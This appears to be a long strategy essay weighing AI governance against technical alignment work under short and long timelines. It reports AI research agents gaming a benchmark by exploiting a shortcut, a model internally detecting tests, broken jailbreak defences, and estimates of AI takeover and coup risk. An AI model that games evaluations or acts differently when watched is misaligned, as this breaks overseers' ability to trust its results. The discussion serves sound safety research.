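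Ball makes exceptions for measures that would help in almost any future, including transparency rules, whistleblower protections, and defences against biological and cyber attacks. He opposed SB 1047 in 2024 but supported SB 53 a year later, partly because new "reasoning" models had impressed him. He mostly agrees with Winter and Bullock on what to do now, but they differ more over how much the state should build. Ball puts more faith in courts, insurers and private inspectors, but Winter and Bullock point out that his own plan for private regulation needs a capable government office to supervise the inspectors.

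Whether Ball is right to wait depends on how much time passes between clear evidence of a danger and the harm. If the gap is a decade, a reactive government can learn from its mistakes. If automated research shortens it to months, a government can react well only with what it has already built. Someone with short timelines could accept everything Ball says about bad rules and still want to hire the staff now.

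### Lintz's case that old plans were obsolete

In January 2025, Lintz argued that short timelines, Trump's return to office and developments such as DeepSeek's cheap models had made many AI governance strategies obsolete. Lintz advised people to heavily discount any plan that needed several years. Lintz now saw less promise in national laws like SB 1047, work with the EU and UK, and near-term appeals to the American left, and more in public communication, building a mass movement, jobs inside the leading companies, and proposals that suited Trump's allies.

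Parts of Lintz's argument have held up well. Forecasts have shortened, and Congress has not passed a national version of SB 1047. Lintz also expected companies to use their best models internally for longer before release, and warned that rules covering only released models would miss the danger. The 2026 break-ins happened during testing, and it is still unclear whether the EU's AI Act covers such cases.

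But several of the strategies that Lintz downgraded worked. California passed SB 53 within nine months, and the EU gained its enforcement powers and opened investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic. In the summer of 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to bar states from regulating AI for up to ten years. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* describes how the plan collapsed less than 24 hours after it had looked like another defeat for AI safety advocates. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

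Lintz gave Democrats a 70% chance of winning the House in 2026 and a 20% chance of winning the Senate, and they won both. Lintz had warned against alienating the left because Democrats might regain power. The sensible lesson from 2025 was to change which governance work got the most effort while keeping the rest going. A group that dropped its Democratic contacts in January 2025 would have needed them again in less than two years.

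### Whether a window is open now

The United States meets most of Kingdon's test for passing a federal AI law. The attack on Hugging Face and the other break-ins gave lawmakers a problem to address. In October, Democratic committee leaders in the House asked OpenAI, Anthropic and three other companies to report cases in which their AI had acted in ways its designers did not intend. Lawmakers also have proposals. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan plans to push for independent evaluation of leading models and clearer liability for harm.

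The election improved the political mood. In an exit poll cited in *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The day after the election, Hashim (2026) predicted in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that Congress would pass a bill in the first few months of 2027 requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models. Hashim thought that losing so badly might even persuade Trump to sign it.

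Trump is the main obstacle to mandatory AI rules, because he has repeatedly dismissed calls for them. Hashim expected Democrats to hold up to 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats. Even with that many, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators and 29 House Republicans to override a veto. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) therefore expects that only light regulation can pass. Ed Mills, a policy analyst quoted by Claims Journal, thinks that a crisis could overcome Trump's opposition and that Democrats could add AI rules to bills Congress must pass every year.

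The Democrats who won are also a varied group with little consensus on AI, as *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* points out (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026). Chuck Schumer, who is likely to lead the Senate, named the effect of data centres on energy costs as a priority. A law on electricity bills may therefore be easier to pass than one on catastrophic risk, and advocates of safety testing may have to attach their proposal to a law about something else.

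Some federal AI law in 2027 looks likely, but binding limits on the most advanced models probably won't pass unless Trump changes his mind or another serious incident occurs. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, argues that Democrats can't wait until 2028 to deliver. Delay is risky because transformative AI has a 53% chance of arriving before the next president takes office in January 2029 under the short reference distribution, and a 20% chance under the middle one.

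### The cost of a false alarm

Telling politicians that AI may transform the world very soon is a good way to get them to prepare, but they may stop listening if it doesn't. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described this problem in *Import AI 405* (March 2025). He separated "no regret" actions, which help whenever powerful AI arrives, from actions that people would regret if it came late. The "no regret" actions included independent testing organisations and better monitoring of the economy. Those people would regret included mandatory testing before release, extreme security inside AI companies, and dramatic public warnings about particular misuses.

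Clark feared that someone who gave such warnings could look like Chicken Little and make people less responsive to later risks. Clark also admitted that the no-regret actions would almost certainly not be enough if powerful AI arrived in 2026 or 2027. Radical Optionality has the same serious problem, because much of its list consists of no-regret actions.

Ord expects a credibility problem in 2027 because the media reported the *AI 2027* scenario as a firm prediction. If nothing dramatic happens that year, people may dismiss everyone who worries about AI, including those who never named a date. Advocates could then have much less influence in 2035, when they might need it most.

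Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, pointed out that people hate looking silly, and so may neglect the unlikely but important possibility that AI arrives early. He acknowledged that too much confident talk about early AI could make it harder for advocates to get attention later, but thought they could guard against this.

Even a well-judged warning will often look wrong afterwards. Ord compares a government facing uncertain timelines to a mayor told that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor should prepare, but four times out of five there will be no eruption. If someone warns that transformative AI could arrive within two years, there is an 82% chance under the middle distribution that it won't.

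One *AI 2027* author defended its choice of year against the charge of crying wolf, saying in a discussion of *Consider chilling out in 2028* that the timeline was an honest belief. Another explained in the replies to Ord that 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when they started writing, and that changing a nearly finished draft would have taken a lot of work. The date may also prove more accurate than Ord feared in March, since the AI Futures Project's November forecast puts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

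A more general reply, from a reader of Ord's essay, is that work aimed at short timelines usually remains useful if AI comes later, and does little harm. Another reader thought experts should warn the public about a serious early risk even if it is less than 50% likely. And if AI keeps improving, an early warning may seem premature in 2030 but not foolish.

Advocates who name a date lose credibility only if AI arrives later, so this risk should worry people with broad timelines much more than people with short ones. Careful wording can reduce the risk. Ord suggests telling people that leading forecasters expect transformative AI by 2040 but consider a date in the 2020s possible. If-then rules reduce it further, because their advocates don't have to name a year. A rule that applies once AI can run a company's research without human help would be just as sensible if that didn't happen until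 2040.

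## How long technical alignment work takes, and what automated research changes

A technical method also passes through stages before it has any effect. Researchers publish the idea, get it working on a realistic model, and persuade a company to build it into a product. The maturation lag ends when a product includes the method, because the method doesn't change how people build or use AI until then.

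### From first paper to product

The modern form of RLHF dates from June 2017, when Christiano, Leike and colleagues published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. People compared short video clips of a simulated robot, and about 900 comparisons were enough to teach it a backflip. OpenAI tried the method on a language model, GPT-2, in 2019. In January 2022 it made its InstructGPT models the default for outside developers, but later disclosed that those versions used a simpler technique, training on answers that people had rated highly. The full method reached a major product, ChatGPT, in November 2022, 65 months after the paper.

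Training on written principles reached a product much faster. In December 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published *Constitutional AI*, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a list of principles, and an AI makes many of the comparisons that people make in RLHF. Three months later, Anthropic released Claude, which used the method. Anthropic still uses it, but in January 2026 it replaced the list with a constitution that explains the reasons for the behaviour it wants.

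The three-month figure understates how long the work took, because Constitutional AI reuses most of RLHF's methods. Counting from the 2017 work on RLHF gives 69 months. New START was also quick because it built on an earlier treaty, START I.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is a middling case. A sparse autoencoder splits a model's internal activity into many features, some of which match recognisable ideas. Two teams showed in September and October 2023 that this worked on small language models, and Anthropic applied it to a commercial model in May 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic used such features to check Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, and found that the model sometimes internally represented being in a test.

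Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers" were probably the quickest safeguard to reach a product, with no long wait between stages. They are separate models that screen what users ask and what the main model answers. Sharma and colleagues published them in January 2025. In automated tests, they cut the success rate of jailbreaks, attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules, from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic included them in the stronger safeguards it switched on with Claude Opus 4 that May.

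| Method | First paper | First use in releasing a major model | Months | Chance of finishing in time: short, middle, broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | June 2017 | November 2022 | 65 | 11%, 47%, 77% |
| Training on written principles | December 2022 | March 2023 | 3 | Over 99% in all three |
| Sparse autoencoders | September 2023 | September 2025 | 24 | 50%, 82%, 95% |
| Constitutional classifiers | January 2025 | May 2025 | 4 | 99%, over 99%, over 99% |

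The last column applies the three reference distributions to a new method with the same lag. It is too optimistic for most research, because the lag starts at publication, which usually comes after months or years of work. The two fastest methods also came from a company improving its own models, whereas an academic with an equally good idea would still have to get a company interested.

### Programmes that stalled

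In 2017 MIRI began a new research programme alongside its work on agent foundations, hired engineers for it and kept most of the results private. In December 2020 MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that the programme had largely failed and that MIRI would stop concentrating on it. In more than three years it had produced no method for others to adopt, and the secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to learn from the failure.

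Other programmes have neither failed nor finished. In May 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed "debate", in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question to help a human judge who could not answer it alone. Debate is one kind of "scalable oversight", which means helping people supervise AI on work they could not check unaided. Eight years later, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), including Irving, still thought it unclear whether debate and two other proposals from 2018 would work for judging difficult research. If a new idea needs at least eight years of work, the chance of finishing in time is at most 4% under the short distribution and at most 32% under the middle one.

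The quick successes all dealt with faults that researchers could see in existing models. Debate and MIRI's programmes were meant for systems that did not exist yet, so nobody could run the decisive test. People with short timelines therefore have good reason to prefer work on visible faults, but the faults that appear only in more capable models may matter most.

### Why more researchers may not help

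Some research can be done in parallel. A hundred people can look for jailbreaks at the same time, and more people will find more jailbreaks. Other research is serial, because each step depends on the result of the last. If researchers need to understand why one training method failed before designing the next, they can't divide the two steps between them and work on both at once.

A simple formula shows how much extra staff can achieve:

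Years needed = serial years + (parallel person-years ÷ number of people)

A hypothetical project would require three years of serial work and 12 person-years of parallel work. It would take four people six years, 12 people four years, and 120 people 3.1 years. Under the short distribution, the chance of finishing before transformative AI arrives is 8% with four people, 19% with 12, and 29% with 120. Hiring more people cannot raise it above 31%, the chance that transformative AI takes more than three years. These estimates are generous because they ignore the time large teams spend coordinating.

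Soares argued in 2022 that alignment probably needs a lot of research that has to be done in sequence, so anything that brings advanced AI closer uses up time that extra researchers cannot replace. If he is right, a large, late increase in funding for technical work will buy less than the same money spent gradually.

The distinction also applies to computing power. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) explain in *TasteVal* that running experiments for longer gives a researcher more rounds of learning from the results, whereas a bigger cluster of chips only allows more experiments in each round.

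Making researchers faster can shorten the serial part of the work, while adding more researchers can't. If AI halved the time each serial step took, the ceiling in the example would rise from 31% to 64%. This is the main reason automation could change the comparison with governance more than any amount of hiring could. However, the calculation assumes a fixed arrival date, and automation may also bring that date closer.

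### Which results carry over to new models

RLHF has carried over from simulated robots to chatbots with few changes, but the behaviour it teaches carries over less dependably from one task to another. In an interview for 80,000 Hours recorded in June 2026, Irving told Reed about Sparrow, a DeepMind model his team trained around 2022. It had learned to avoid racist remarks when answering factual questions, but after the team also trained it on poetry, it readily wrote racist poems.

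Defences against human attackers tend to lose their value quickly, because the attackers adapt. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences and broke most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Anthropic's classifiers did better, but when the company invited the public to attack them in February 2025, four people got through all eight levels of the challenge within about a week. Anthropic published a redesigned version of the classifiers less than a year later.

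Sparse autoencoders are harder to judge. In March 2025 a Google DeepMind team reported that they were worse than linear probes, a simpler, older tool, at recognising harmful requests in unfamiliar settings, and the team moved much of its effort to other work. Anthropic used sparse autoencoders on Sonnet 4.5 six months later. The method seems useful for exploring a model but poor at monitoring it for misuse, so how much value it has lost depends on the task.

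Some alignment theory has lost value because AI developed in an unexpected direction. Much of the work on agent foundations assumed agents with explicit goals. Language models learn from data, and nobody can identify a model's goal by inspecting it. The mathematics is still correct, but nobody has managed the extra step needed to apply it to these models.

A project that takes four months may therefore need to be redone every year, and its budget should include that later work. Benchmarks also need updating, because they become too easy as models grow more capable.

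### How good AI is at research

The METR estimate behind the short forecasts of November 2026 has several limits. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, and that the estimated speed-up at Anthropic falls from about 2 times to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR also discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

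TasteVal directly tests one research skill, the ability to choose experiments and learn from them. An AI "Researcher" designs each experiment and interprets the result. A separate AI "Coder", the same in every run, writes and runs the code, so the Researcher's own programming skill doesn't affect its score. The eight tasks include choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip and 120 hours overall.

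Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to play the Researcher under the same limits. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard. A model's score, called its "compute multiplier", is the number of chip-hours the expert needed to reach a given result divided by the number the model needed. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts.

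The best models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But the quality of their final results doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The speed at which models reach good results has therefore been improving much faster than the quality of their final results.

Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas in 540 of the models' submissions and found no component that wasn't already in the literature. The same was true of the human experts' submissions, so this result tells us little about whether people are more inventive. Forty chip-hours may not be enough for people or models to invent much.

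A smaller experiment is more relevant to alignment, where researchers usually can't score their progress because they have no direct measure of how a future model will behave. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four tasks, so the models had to judge for themselves whether they were making progress. The multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop is not statistically significant, and the experts used for comparison could see their scores.

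TasteVal doesn't test the choice of research problem, which is hard to grade because experts disagree about it. Anthropic built a benchmark of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, using experienced researchers' preferences as the answers, and estimated that human researchers would agree with those answers only 77% of the time. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), Zhong, Xu and colleagues had six models write more than 90,000 proposals from the literature available in 2025, and compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did far worse on concrete approaches. The test rewards similarity to what researchers published, so a brilliant idea that nobody else had would also score badly.

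The result in Owen and Bye's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) is harder to dismiss. They asked recent models to discover a training technique as good as one published by human researchers, which the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the published technique's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The test covered only one technique, but the models failed even though they had a clear target.

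### AI researchers working on alignment

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set nine AI agents to work on a problem that stands in for people supervising AI smarter than themselves (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). A small, weak model supplies the training labels for a stronger one, and the agents try to make the stronger model perform as well as if it had learned from correct answers. A score of 0 means the stronger model does no better than the weak one, and 1 means it fully reaches that goal.

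Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. They also cheated in ways the researchers hadn't expected. On a set of mathematics problems, for instance, they exploited the fact that the most common answer was often right, which let them score well without solving the supervision problem.

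The success didn't carry over when Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' best ideas on a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system. The improvement was too small to distinguish from noise, though they suspect that they applied the idea badly.

A second experiment, published in August, had better results. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents ten known faults to fix, including deception, flattery and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Teams of five agents proposed training methods, tested each with about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and shared what they learned. For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had not seen. The methods Chen and colleagues tried on larger models, up to 4.7 times the size, still worked.

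For comparison, 28 experienced researchers each spent up to eight hours devising a method for one of seven faults. The agents beat the best human idea for all seven faults, taking 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a human $150. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this setup favored the agents, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

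Chen and colleagues then asked Claude Sonnet 5 to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version's alignment score reached 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. This is the paper's most important result for anyone planning research now, because it comes close to what a company would need. However, the result covers only the ten faults the researchers knew how to measure.

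AI agents cannot measure their progress on faults that nobody has noticed. Other faults may appear only after a model has worked for days, so each test for them takes days. Chen and colleagues therefore expect alignment research to speed up less than capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get.

Automating alignment research improves the odds of finishing in time only if alignment research speeds up more than the rest of AI research, or if companies choose to give it more of their computing power. If AI doubled the speed of both alignment research and AI development, a six-year project would take three years, but an arrival date six years away would also move to three. The project's chance of finishing first would not change. In a rough exercise, Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Project's model, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030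 to late 2028.

### Does automation make human technical work less valuable?

One could infer from these results that people should leave technical work for governance, because AI will soon do the research faster and for less money. Suppose 600 people work on alignment for two years (1,200 person-years), and companies then run AI equivalent to 10,000 researchers for six months (5,000 person-years). The humans would have contributed less than a fifth of the total. If returns diminish, the AI might have done most of their work anyway.

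The opposite inference is that early human work becomes more valuable, because it determines what the automated researchers try to achieve and whether anyone can trust their results. Chen's agents could work on deception because people had already built tests for it. Wen and colleagues concluded that the bottleneck was moving from generating and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can optimize for without gaming them. If this is right, human and automated work are complements, and having more AI researchers makes good tests more valuable.

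Bowkis and colleagues, writing at the UK AI Security Institute, make the strongest case for working on checks now. They assume the AIs doing the research aren't trying to sabotage it, but alignment research still involves judgements that people make badly, such as how far a test on today's models applies to a more capable one. Training an AI to satisfy human reviewers will tend to remove the mistakes reviewers notice and leave the ones they don't. The AI may also make mistakes unlike any a human would make, or rely on arguments no human can follow.

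Errors that many studies share are especially dangerous. Suppose ten tests each have a 30% chance of missing a dangerous model. If the tests are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about six in a million. But if all ten depend on one assumption, and there is a 5% chance that it is false and makes every test useless, the chance that all ten miss the model is at least 5%. Automated researchers with the same training are likely to share such assumptions, and a company that counts their ten reassuring papers as ten separate pieces of evidence could confidently release a dangerous model.

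The evidence is less clear on whether people need to choose the research directions. Wen's agents did much better when each started from a different assigned direction, because otherwise they all drifted towards the same few ideas. Chen's agents did no better when they started from human researchers' ideas. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a study of research agents that build benchmarks, found that humans were still pivotal, particularly in coming up with ideas. These findings are consistent if agents can work out how to reach a fixed goal but still need help choosing the goal.

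So the two inferences apply to different jobs. Someone whose job is adjusting training methods to reduce a well-measured fault is doing work that AI can already do cheaply, and should probably do something else. They could move to governance, or they could design tests for faults that take days to appear, find ways to check AI-written research, or secure the systems that the agents run on. The results so far support moving people within technical work more clearly than moving them out of it.

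Irving does think many safety researchers at AI companies should join governments. He told Reed this was because the companies already have a lot of them, so each one adds less there than in a government or a nonprofit; he didn't base it on automation. He also thinks theory may be unusually easy to automate, because AI can suggest conjectures, look for counterexamples and check proofs. His organisation, Resolution, is hiring mathematicians to work with AI on this. If it succeeds, slow theory of the kind that MIRI pursued could become much faster, and its long lags in the past would be a poor guide to how long future work will take.

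Work on checks has to be ready when companies start relying on automated researchers, which may be well before transformative AI. If they start one year before transformative AI, a one-year project will finish in time only if transformative AI is more than two years away. This earlier deadline lowers the project's chance of finishing in time from 81% to 50% under the short distribution, and from 95% to 82% under the middle one. This is a reason to start immediately and not to count on a large programme of new theory being ready.

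### Which parts of governance AI can speed up

AI can also speed up some governance work. It can draft bills, compare them with existing law, sort thousands of public comments and read the safety reports that companies have to publish. Technical standards are a promising case, since their late arrival helped delay the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems. AI could also help engineers build the tools for verifying compliance with treaties.

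Other steps take time for reasons unrelated to the amount of work. The next US presidential election is in November 2028, however quickly anyone can write a bill. A treaty still needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate. A consultation period gives people time to learn about a rule and object to it, so cutting it to a few hours because AI could read the replies would defeat its purpose.

The formula for serial work applies here too. Suppose a law takes four years, including a year and a half of research, drafting and technical standards. If AI made those parts ten times faster, the law would take about 2.7 years, and its chance of arriving in time would rise from 19% to 36% under the short distribution. But better AI would not shorten the remaining two and a half years of politics. Opponents might also use AI to write more objections and find more grounds for a lawsuit.

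Trust is another limit. Irving told Reed that governments sometimes listen only to other governments. When he was at the UK AI Security Institute, it could present its own research to another country alongside work by independent groups such as METR, and get a better hearing than those groups would have had alone. Large numbers of competent AI-written reports would not replace that trust between governments. They might make officials rely on it more, because officials would have too much to read and no easy way to tell which reports were sound.

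If automation shortens technical projects and brings transformative AI closer, but doesn't speed up elections or ratification, governance will have less time relative to what it needs. That affects the order of work as well as how funding is split between governance and technical work. A funder can sensibly postpone some well-defined technical research until AI can do it for a few dollars an hour, but postponing the slow parts of governance has no such benefit because they will take just as long next year.

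## Which arrival dates deserve the most effort

The survival probability is the chance that a project finishes in time. It doesn't measure how much the finished work would help, which can also depend on when AI arrives. One more researcher probably matters more if AI arrives when the field has 1,000 people than when it has 50,000.

Leverage is the expected effect of a unit of effort if AI arrives at a given time, leaving aside how likely that time is. To value a piece of work, multiply the chance of each arrival date by the leverage at that date and add up the results:

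Value = p₁ × leverage₁ + p₂ × leverage₂ + …

The survival calculation is a special case of this sum, in which leverage is zero until the project finishes and constant afterwards.

Less likely arrival dates can deserve more effort if work does more good in those cases. Under the middle reference distribution, transformative AI has a 30% chance of arriving within three years. Suppose an hour of work does four times as much good in those early cases as in later ones. The early cases then account for 63% of the expected value of work that takes effect at once. A five-year project misses all of them, so it has only 26% of the expected value of equally good immediate work, rather than the 50% given by the survival calculation alone.

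### Ord's case for doing specific work later

Much of this thinking goes back to July 2014, when Ord asked in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* how the value of work depends on when it is done. Existential risks are those that could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects.

Ord's main reason for delay was that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what would help. Someone might spend a decade making self-improving AI safer, then find that other researchers would have done the same work anyway, or that regulating AI research mattered more. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

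Some early work doesn't have this problem. Course setting, or working out what the field should do, helps more the sooner it happens. So does self-improvement, such as training people or gaining political influence, because people can use what they gain for longer. Growth can matter most of all. Ord guessed that an hour of early recruiting could easily produce a hundred hours of work later. He therefore recommended more of these three activities over the following decade and more research on specific risks after that.

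He allowed some exceptions, because a field needs some early research to find out whether a risk is real, earn respect from other academics and give new members something concrete to work on.

The history of alignment research gives Ord's argument mixed support. Early work on agent foundations suffered from near-sightedness and has not carried over to language models. RLHF has lasted, but its modern form dates from only three years after Ord's essay.

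Ord's advice also depended on the forecasts of the time. In a survey of 174 experts, the median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, so Ord expected most of the risk from AI to be at least 25 years away. Researchers can now study models that may closely resemble the dangerous ones, and there may be much less time for growth to produce results. Both changes are reasons to favour direct work more than Ord did in 2014.

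### Why early arrival can deserve more than its share

Ord later added a note crediting Owen Cotton-Barratt with a major reason to do direct work early. If AI comes soon, few people will have worked on the problem by then, so each of them matters more.

Cotton-Barratt turned this into a model in 2015. He compared two problems: making AI safe if it arrives within 20 years (S, for soon) and making it safe if it arrives 20 to 70 years from now (L, for later). The model starts from ignorance about how hard the problem is. Suppose it might take anything from 10 to 10,000 person-years to solve, and each tenfold range is equally likely. Going from 10 to 100 person-years then adds a third to the chance of success, and so does going from 100 to 1,000. The chance of success rises with the logarithm of total effort:

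Chance of success = a + b × ln(total effort)

The effect of one more unit of effort is the slope of this curve, which is b divided by total effort. An extra person-year therefore has ten times as much effect when the total will be 100 person-years as when it will be 1,000.

Let p be the chance of facing a problem and r the total effort that people will have put into it by the deadline. Let n be the relevance of work done now, which is lower when near-sightedness is worse. If b is about the same for both problems, a marginal unit of work is worth p × n / r, and the two problems compare like this:

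Value of S ÷ value of L = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Cotton-Barratt argued that b would not differ much between the two problems. Even if the possible difficulty of one spanned six powers of ten and that of the other only three, b would differ by at most a factor of two.

Total effort, r, is uncertain, and Cotton-Barratt pointed out that the right figure to use is the average of 1/r. This average gives the most weight to cases where few other people work on the problem. If the total is equally likely to be 100 or 1,000 person-years, an extra person-year is worth as much as it would be with a known total of 182, well below the ordinary average of 550.

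He collected estimates of the ratios from colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford University. Eight people estimated the probabilities after a discussion. He had five estimates for each of the other ratios, made without discussion.

| Ratio | What it compares | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| p(S)/p(L) | Chance of early arrival against late arrival | 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
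| n(S)/n(L) | Relevance of present work | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| r(L)/r(S) | Total effort by the deadline | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| h(L)/h(S) | Work done so far | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

Using the median estimates, work on early arrival is worth about 3.3 times as much as work on late arrival (0.22 × 1.5 × 10). Cotton-Barratt's colleagues thought early arrival was much less likely, but they expected ten times as much total effort if AI came late.

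The last row of the table belongs to a second model, which drops the assumption that work done today has no effect on how much others do later. Suppose the total work on each problem grows exponentially, and that growth comes from the attention the problem has already received. Anyone who raises the total by 1% today then leaves it 1% higher at every later date. With logarithmic returns, an extra 1% adds the same amount to the chance of success whenever AI arrives, so the size of the eventual total no longer matters. What matters is how much one unit adds to the work already done, h. It adds proportionally more to the smaller total, so the comparison becomes:

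Value of S ÷ value of L = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S)

This gives 0.22 × 3, or about 0.66, so work on late arrival is worth about 1.5 times as much as work on early arrival. Cotton-Barratt thought this model overvalued work on late arrival because it assumes that growth never levels off. He designed the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the true value to lie between their results.

The estimates vary too much to support a precise answer. The first model gives 0.12 with the lowest figure for each ratio and 153 with the highest. Cotton-Barratt only weakly favoured more work on early arrival. He was more confident that neither problem beats the other by several orders of magnitude, so an excellent opportunity on one is usually better than an ordinary opportunity on the other.

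The result also depends heavily on the assumption of logarithmic returns, as he acknowledged. If success rose with the square root of effort, a tenfold difference in total effort would change the value of an extra unit by a factor of only about 3.2. The first model would then give 1.04, and early arrival would have no advantage. Logarithmic returns are also the wrong assumption for anyone who thinks they know roughly how hard the problem is. If alignment is known to need 10,000 person-years and people can do only 3,000 before an early arrival, an extra person-year achieves nothing if AI arrives early, however neglected the problem is. This is the main disagreement between people who see early arrival as neglected and people who see it as hopeless.

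### The same model with current forecasts

Cotton-Barratt's median of 0.22 for p(S)/p(L) implies about an 18% chance of early arrival, if AI arrives within 70 years. Forecasts now put arrival much earlier. In late October 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance that someone would announce the first general AI system by late March 2028, and a 75% chance by October 2036. With the same 20-year cut-off, counted from 2026, p(S)/p(L) is at least 3. If the other medians stayed the same, the first model's result would be at least 45 and the second's at least 9.

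But a 20-year cut-off is no longer much use, because a funder in 2026 mostly needs to choose between preparing for the next year or two and preparing for the 2030s. Cotton-Barratt called his cut-off somewhat arbitrary and invited readers to change it.

Late March 2028 is a convenient alternative. Metaculus forecasters give arrival before then a 25% chance, and arrival between then and October 2036 a 50% chance, so the probability ratio is 0.5. McAleese's headcounts rose from 400 people in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025, or about 40% a year. If total effort grows at the same rate, it will be about 2.75 times as large in late 2030 as in late 2027, which are reasonable typical dates for the two periods. With the old median of 1.5 for relevance, the first model gives 0.5 × 1.5 × 2.75, or about 2.1. If work so far has helped equally with both periods, the growth model gives 0.5.

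The two models therefore still differ on which period deserves more effort, by about as much as in 2015. Under the first model, the early period deserves more if AI is more than 24% as likely to arrive then as in the later period, so a 10% chance of early arrival would justify as much effort as a 41% chance of later arrival.

Forecasters disagree about whether early arrival is that likely. The 35–65% range from Lifland and colleagues makes arrival before 2028 0.54 to 1.9 times as likely as later arrival. At the other extreme, the LEAP forecasting panel's median date for AGI was 2050, according to Lee (2026) in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. LEAP's definition requires AI to outperform the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The survey closed in May 2026, months before METR estimated how fast Anthropic was progressing, so it deserves less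 weight now than it did in the spring.

### What success is worth at each date

Cotton-Barratt's model assumes that preventing a catastrophe is equally valuable whenever AI arrives. Mia Taylor and William MacAskill question this in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a research note Forethought published in January 2026. They consider three scenarios, in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

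In the 2027 scenario, a leading American company probably develops advanced AI first, and progress then speeds up sharply. Governments have adopted little AI, and no binding treaty limits it. By 2035 the leader might be a different company, a government project or China. By 2045 the United States and China are about equally likely to lead, and the final stages of progress are probably slower.

Taylor and MacAskill divide the value of the future into two factors:

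Value of the future = chance of avoiding AI takeover × value of the future without a takeover

Technical safeguards might raise the chance of avoiding a takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humans. Stopping a few people from using AI to stage a coup would make the future better even if no takeover was going to happen. The chance of avoiding a takeover is multiplied by how good the future would be without one, so preventing a takeover is worth more at dates when that future would go well.

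To estimate the value of the future without a takeover, they assumed that nearly all of that value depends on reaching something close to the best possible future. They then listed what could prevent that and guessed the chance of avoiding each problem. The table gives their figures for 2027, 2035 and 2045, in that order, and each row assumes success in the rows above it.

| Chance of | Taylor | MacAskill |
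|---|---|---|
| Avoiding rule by fewer than 20 people | 76%, 80%, 75% | 80.1%, 86.5%, 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or pandemics | 97%, 96%, 95% | 98.5%, 97%, 95.5% |
| Giving power to people with good enough values | 57%, 65%, 55% | 16%, 19.5%, 13.7% |
| Thinking and bargaining well enough to act on those values | 50%, 55%, 40% | 34.5%, 41.6%, 40.1% |
| Resulting value of the future | 0.21, 0.27, 0.14 | 0.044, 0.068, 0.043 |

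Taylor's figures for coups explain the first row. In the 2027 scenario, Taylor gives the United States an 85% chance of a decisive lead over every rival and, if it gets that lead, a 22% risk that a small group then seizes power. China has a 10% chance of such a lead and, if it gets one, about a 50% risk of extreme concentration of power. The combined risk is about 24%, which leaves the 76% in the table. By 2045 the American coup risk falls to 7%, because slower progress gives people more time to prepare, but China's chance of a decisive lead rises to 50%.

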